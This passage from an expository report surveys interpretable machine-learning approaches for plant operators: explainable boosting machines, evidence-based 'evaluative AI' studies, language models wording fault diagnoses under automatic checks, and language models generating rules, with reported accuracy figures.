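$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=f_0+\sum_i f_i(x_i)+\sum_{(i,j)\in P}f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

Here $p$ is the predicted probability, each $f_i$ is a curve for one feature, and $P$ is a short list of feature pairs allowed to interact. Researchers use the same kind of decomposition to explain opaque models, but this one stops at pairs and has no remainder. The program learns the curves from many small trees, each using only one feature, and then adds the pairs that most reduce the remaining error.

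This form avoids much of the length that makes rule sets unwieldy. An ordinary rule set needs ten rules to raise an alarm when at least three of five readings are abnormal. An additive model can instead start at −5 and add 2 for each abnormal reading. Three abnormal readings give a score of +1, or a probability of 73%, and two give −1, or 27%. The alarm that depends on half the temperature plus four times the vibration needs only two curves, whereas a rule set needs 25 rules to get within 1%. But no model limited to pairwise interactions can reproduce a lamp that is on only when an odd number of three switches are up.

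The contributions are also harder to read than they look, because they add up in log-odds. A contribution of +1 raises a 5% risk to 12.5% and a 50% risk to 73%. A display could convert the total into a percentage, but it could not give each feature a fixed number of percentage points.

Interactions are also hard to read. Developers usually draw them as coloured maps with one feature on each axis, and only a few of the 32 laypeople in the study by Jin and colleagues could read such a map correctly. A model with 50 features has 50 curves before it includes any pairs, and people who saw just eight weights in the apartment experiments became worse at noticing unusual cases. An explainable boosting machine gives an exact account of each prediction, but the operator may still need a shorter one.

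### How much accuracy readable models lose

On tabular data, the best readable models often perform almost as well as less readable ones. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compared an explainable boosting machine with nine other models. In one of the main comparisons, the explainable boosting machine scored 0.8430, against 0.8439 for CatBoost and 0.8430 for XGBoost, two widely used programs for boosted trees, and 0.8440 for TabICL, a large model pretrained for tables. The researchers had decided beforehand to treat differences below 0.005 as unimportant. The explainable boosting machine took 0.1 seconds to score 88,413 people, while TabICL took about 19 minutes on a graphics processor.

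That is a single medical survey, and sensor data from a plant may behave differently. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, did best at predicting quantities. Methods that explicitly search for the smallest possible model took much longer to train. *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025) also found that explainable boosting machines performed strongly, although its own readable network did better.

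Some readable models predict much better than others. *XNNTab* (2025) compared several models on seven datasets using the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms and is 1 for a perfect model. The comparison didn't include an explainable boosting machine. On one dataset, XGBoost scored 0.942, a decision tree 0.844 and logistic regression, which gives each feature a single weight, 0.476. On another, XGBoost scored 0.638 and the tree 0.448. The paper's own model, a neural network that uses a sparse autoencoder to make its internal features readable, came within 0.02 of XGBoost on six of the seven datasets. Plant staff who try only a decision tree could wrongly conclude that they need an opaque model.

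The case for readable models is much weaker for images and text. The brightness of one pixel means almost nothing by itself, because a crack in a pipe can appear anywhere in a photo. A model with separate terms for pixels and pairs of pixels can't express "there is a crack somewhere". Rule learners have a similar difficulty with text. *RLIE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that conventional rule learners need a list of possible conditions in advance, which limits what they can express about open-ended writing. Developers can have an opaque network detect the crack and a readable model decide what to do about it, but then the step most likely to go wrong is still opaque.

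For a pump with a few dozen sensors, it makes sense to train an explainable boosting machine first and switch to an opaque model only if the opaque model performs clearly better on the plant's own data. However, Miller doubts that a readable model counts as decision support, because it shows how it reached its recommendation but leaves the user to work out the alternatives.

### Evidence for and against the operator's own idea

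Miller proposes that for some decisions the user should suggest a possible answer and the system should show the evidence for and against it, without making a recommendation. In Miller's example, a doctor examines a skin lesion that could be any of seven conditions, and the system highlights the three most likely. When the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer, the system lists the lesion's position, colour, scarring and bleeding as evidence for it, and the asymmetric shape, itching and recent change of colour as evidence against.

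Miller bases the proposal on research into how experts decide. They tend to use intuition to narrow down the options and then test those that remain. In a study of trainee anaesthetists that Miller cites, those who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind did not do much better. Those who did best quickly settled on an idea and then looked for evidence against it. A recommendation with reasons makes this harder, because the reasons are mainly evidence for the recommendation.

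The approach fits how the pulp operators already worked, since most of them made their own forecasts and largely ignored the model's explanations. But it takes time. Miller intends it for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, and acknowledges that it probably won't reduce mental effort and that people may ignore the evidence too. It could help an engineer decide whether to open up the pump, but it probably wouldn't help an operator with ten alarms on the screen.

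Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, turned the idea into a working system. For each possible answer $h$ and each feature value $x_i$, they calculate the weight of evidence:

$$W(h,x_i)=\log\frac{P(x_i\text{ if }h\text{ is true})}{P(x_i\text{ if }h\text{ is false})}$$

The fraction compares how common the value is when $h$ is true with how common it is when $h$ is false. Suppose a temperature alarm must come from either a worn bearing or a faulty sensor. If high vibration occurs with 80% of worn bearings and 10% of faulty sensors, the weight of high vibration for a worn bearing is log 8, or +2.1. If normal oil temperature occurs with 20% of worn bearings and 90% of faulty sensors, its weight is −1.5. The two weights add up to about +0.6. If the two causes were equally likely beforehand, the probability of a worn bearing is now 64%.

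The operator sees both items and may know, for example, that the oil gauge has been unreliable. But adding the weights assumes that the readings are independent given each cause. If two thermometers measure nearly the same thing, the sum counts that evidence twice.

Le and colleagues tested the system on laypeople, who had to judge whether a house would sell for a low, medium or high price. People who saw the evidence for all three prices made better decisions than those who saw a recommendation with its evidence. They followed wrong advice less often, but also used correct advice slightly less. The researchers hid the model's own choice, but participants could still see which price had the most support, so some may have worked out the recommendation themselves.

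Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no such benefit. In this experiment, 375 people in Germany estimated the probability that each of four strangers earned more than the median income. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25.

| Help given | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
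|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 |
| All evidence, no recommendation | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence for and against, on request | 0.230 | 52 |

The differences in score were not statistically significant, and four estimates per person are a noisy measure. The model was also not much better than the participants, which left little room for improvement. Still, the version closest to Miller's proposal had the worst average, and participants took significantly longer with it than with a plain recommendation. When Miller asked an audience of over 100 which kind of adviser they would want, only three preferred the one who just gives an answer. But in Kornowicz's experiment, more than a third of those who could request the evidence didn't look at both sides every time.

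In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) studied the kinds of mistakes people make. They asked 290 laypeople whether a given theme was present among 16 words, using AI output that was right 70% of the time. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the types of help. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who got only a recommendation.

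To compare the mistakes, the researchers calculated how much evidence people needed before they said yes:

$$c=-\tfrac12\big[Z(H)+Z(F)\big]$$

$H$ is the share of real themes that people found, $F$ is the share of absent themes that they wrongly reported, and $Z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Suppose half of the themes are real. Someone with $H$ = 70% and $F$ = 30% is right 70% of the time, and so is someone with $H$ = 80% and $F$ = 40%. But $c$ is 0 for the first person and −0.29 for the second, who reports a theme on weaker evidence.

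Recommendations lowered $c$ by 0.19 compared with no help, and recommendations with explanations lowered it by 0.34. Exploring the evidence without a recommendation made no significant difference. Knowing more about the task improved people's ability to tell real themes from absent ones but had no effect on $c$. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are just as susceptible as novices, but this goes too far because their experiment included no professionals.

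A lower threshold isn't necessarily bad. Benk and Miller describe the people without help as cautious, and a control room may prefer a few extra false alarms to a missed fault. The risk is that the design of the display can change this balance without anyone deciding to, and overall accuracy doesn't reveal the change.

### Letting a language model word the explanation

A language model can turn technical output into a sentence that an operator can read at a glance, but it can also invent a reason. To address this, Klymenko (2026), in *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language*, leaves the diagnosis to conventional detection programs. When a reading behaves unexpectedly, these programs decide whether the process has changed, the instrument is faulty or the data was corrupted in transit, or they leave the cause undetermined. A language model running on a local computer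 then receives the verdict and the evidence, and writes two or three sentences for the operator.

A program shows the text only if it passes six checks:

1. The reply has the required format, with a cause, an explanation and a next step.
2. It names the cause that the detectors decided on.
3. Every number in the explanation occurs in the evidence, exactly or correctly rounded. For example, 7.43 may become 7.4 but not 7.5.
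4. The next step is on a short list of permitted steps for that cause.
5. No sentence asserts a different cause.
6. The explanation has no more than 80 words.

If a text fails any of these checks, or the language model doesn't respond, the operator gets a fixed template filled in with the verdict, some of the evidence and a permitted next step.

Klymenko tested four models on 260 simulated incidents involving a tank's level or a heated vessel's temperature. One model ran in two software frameworks, for a total of 1,300 explanations. In a separate test, the models had to find the cause themselves, either from the detectors' evidence without their verdict or from the raw readings. The detectors were right in 90% of the incidents.

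| Model (billions of parameters) | Texts that passed | Passed texts that quote a measurement | Typical time | Right cause from evidence | Right cause from readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3) | 260 of 260 | 14% | 0.2 s | 52% | 38% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7) | 520 of 520 | 15% | 0.5 s | 59% | 38% |
| Mistral (7) | 256 of 260 | 45% | 0.6 s | 47% | 5% |
| Qwen 2.5 (32) | 260 of 260 | 65% | 14.7 s | 52% | 41% |

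Of the 1,300 texts, 1,296 passed and the other four were missing a bracket. When Klymenko made the model server fail on purpose, the template took at most 10.3 seconds to appear.

A text can pass the checks and still be wrong. Klymenko rated 50 of the accepted texts and found 46 faithful to the evidence. The other four came from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Three described growing noise in a signal as a constant error, and one described a sudden jump as "bias or drift". The checks confirm that a number occurs in the evidence but not that the text uses it correctly. For example, two explanations said a value had been stuck for 40 seconds, when that was how long the detectors took to decide.

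The checks also don't require a text to be complete. If someone used the same system to word the pump's rules, "the risk is 60% because the temperature is above 80 °C" would pass, even though it omits the vibration condition. A system for wording rules would also need to check that every condition appears.

The most serious limitation is that the second check requires the text to support the detectors' verdict, even when that verdict is wrong. The detectors were wrong in 26 of the 260 incidents, and every accepted text for those incidents explained the wrong cause. A fluent explanation may well make a wrong verdict more convincing. However, letting the language models overrule the detectors would have made things worse. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model found the right cause in nine of the 26 incidents, but it also disagreed with the detectors in 89 of the 234 they had got right.

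The models did especially badly on corrupted data. The detectors identified all 100 such incidents, while the models identified between 20 and 57 from the same evidence. When they had only the readings, two of the models attributed the incident to the instrument almost every time.

These results are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026, because all four models tested were small and about two years old. The incidents also came from Klymenko's own benchmark for these detectors. Stronger models might find the cause much more often, and maintenance logs and neighbouring sensors in real plants could help them do so.

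No operator took part, and Klymenko, who built the system, was the only person to rate the texts. It is therefore unclear whether the language model improves on the template. Eight of the ten Llama texts in the rated sample restated what the cause means and used none of the evidence, so they gave less information than the template would have. A plant could start with the template and add a language model only if its operators find the model's text more useful.

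### Letting a language model write the rules

Some researchers have language models write the rules. The simplest way is to show the model the data and ask. Alaswad, Aljaddouh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Rules for Heart Disease Prediction*, gave GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the training part of a dataset of 303 patients and asked each once for a short rule list. Claude's list classified 80.3% of the test patients correctly and GPT-4o's 70.5%, compared with 90.2% for a random forest and 86.9% for an ordinary decision tree.

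Of about 61 test patients, the tree classified only two fewer correctly than the forest, while Claude's rules classified six fewer and GPT-4o's twelve fewer. Even this comparison is doubtful, because the trained models and the rules apparently weren't tested on the same patients. The published scores imply that 29 patients had heart disease in the test of the models and 33 in the test of the rules.

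Reading the rules reveals more than the scores do. The first line of GPT-4o's list is unnecessary, because the second gives the same output for every patient the first covers. Both lists have a line that predicts *no* heart disease when exercise causes a large ST depression, a change in the heart's electrical trace that doctors normally treat as a warning sign. It looks as if the data had the labels for sick and healthy patients reversed, although Alaswad and colleagues write that the rules align with medical intuition. A reversal wouldn't have lowered any of the accuracy figures, but a cardiologist would probably spot it in the rules within a minute.

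Yang and colleagues use language models for rules about text and leave the arithmetic to an ordinary statistical method:

1. A language model reads 20 examples and proposes up to five rules in plain English.
2. It judges every training text by every rule. Each rule can point to yes, point to no, or not apply. The program drops rules that apply to less than 20% of the texts.
3. Logistic regression gives each rule a weight, and a penalty pushes the weights of unhelpful rules to zero.
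4. The language model sees the 20 examples with the largest errors and suggests better rules. The program keeps at most ten rules and repeats the process until the results stop improving.

Yang and colleagues tested this on six tasks, such as spotting fake reviews and predicting which of two tweets people will share more. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the weighted rules were right in 73.5% of cases on average. When the language model received the rules and made the decision itself, it was right in 70.8%. Adding the weights to its instructions lowered this to 68.6%. They conclude, as Klymenko does, that the language model should handle the wording and a conventional program should make the final decision. A stronger model might use the weights better.

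On all six tasks, the weighted rules also did better than asking the same model without rules. Yang and colleagues didn't compare them with an opaque network trained for each task, so it is unclear how much using readable rules reduces accuracy on text.

The rules are short, but they are vaguer than "temperature above 80 °C". One rule is that headlines provoke curiosity if they present the content as a surprising outcome. Anyone can understand this, but people may disagree about whether a headline qualifies, and in this system a language model classifies each headline. The reader can follow how the program combines these classifications without knowing how the model reached them.

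Rules for a plant often need to include time, because an adjustment may take hours to have an effect. Biswas, Pedrielli and Candan (2026), in *Causality by Abstraction*, have GPT-4.1 write rules of the form

$$\square_{[t_1,t_2]}\big(\text{SlowRise}(X_1)\wedge\text{Low}(X_2)\big)\rightarrow\lozenge_{[t_3,t_4]}\,\text{Peak}(Y)$$

Under this rule, if $X_1$ rises slowly and $X_2$ stays low throughout one period, $Y$ will peak at some point in a later period. For a pulp plant, such a rule could predict a kappa peak a few hours after a certain pattern in the chemical dose and temperature.

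The method of Biswas and colleagues needs a simulator of the process. It first finds 20 different series of inputs that lead to almost the same output, then gives a language model a few typical ones without explaining what the variables stand for. The model writes rules and uses them to create a new series of inputs. The simulator runs these inputs, and if they don't produce the expected output, the model revises the rules. In tests with simulators of an epidemic and of a supermarket's electricity use, the final inputs closely reproduced the target output.

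Running the simulator again is a stronger check than comparing numbers in a text, because it tests whether the rules work. The process isn't fully automatic yet, because the researchers added some instructions by hand, such as one that the inputs should not oscillate, after seeing what had gone wrong. The rules describe the simulator, so they will be wrong about the plant wherever the simulator is.
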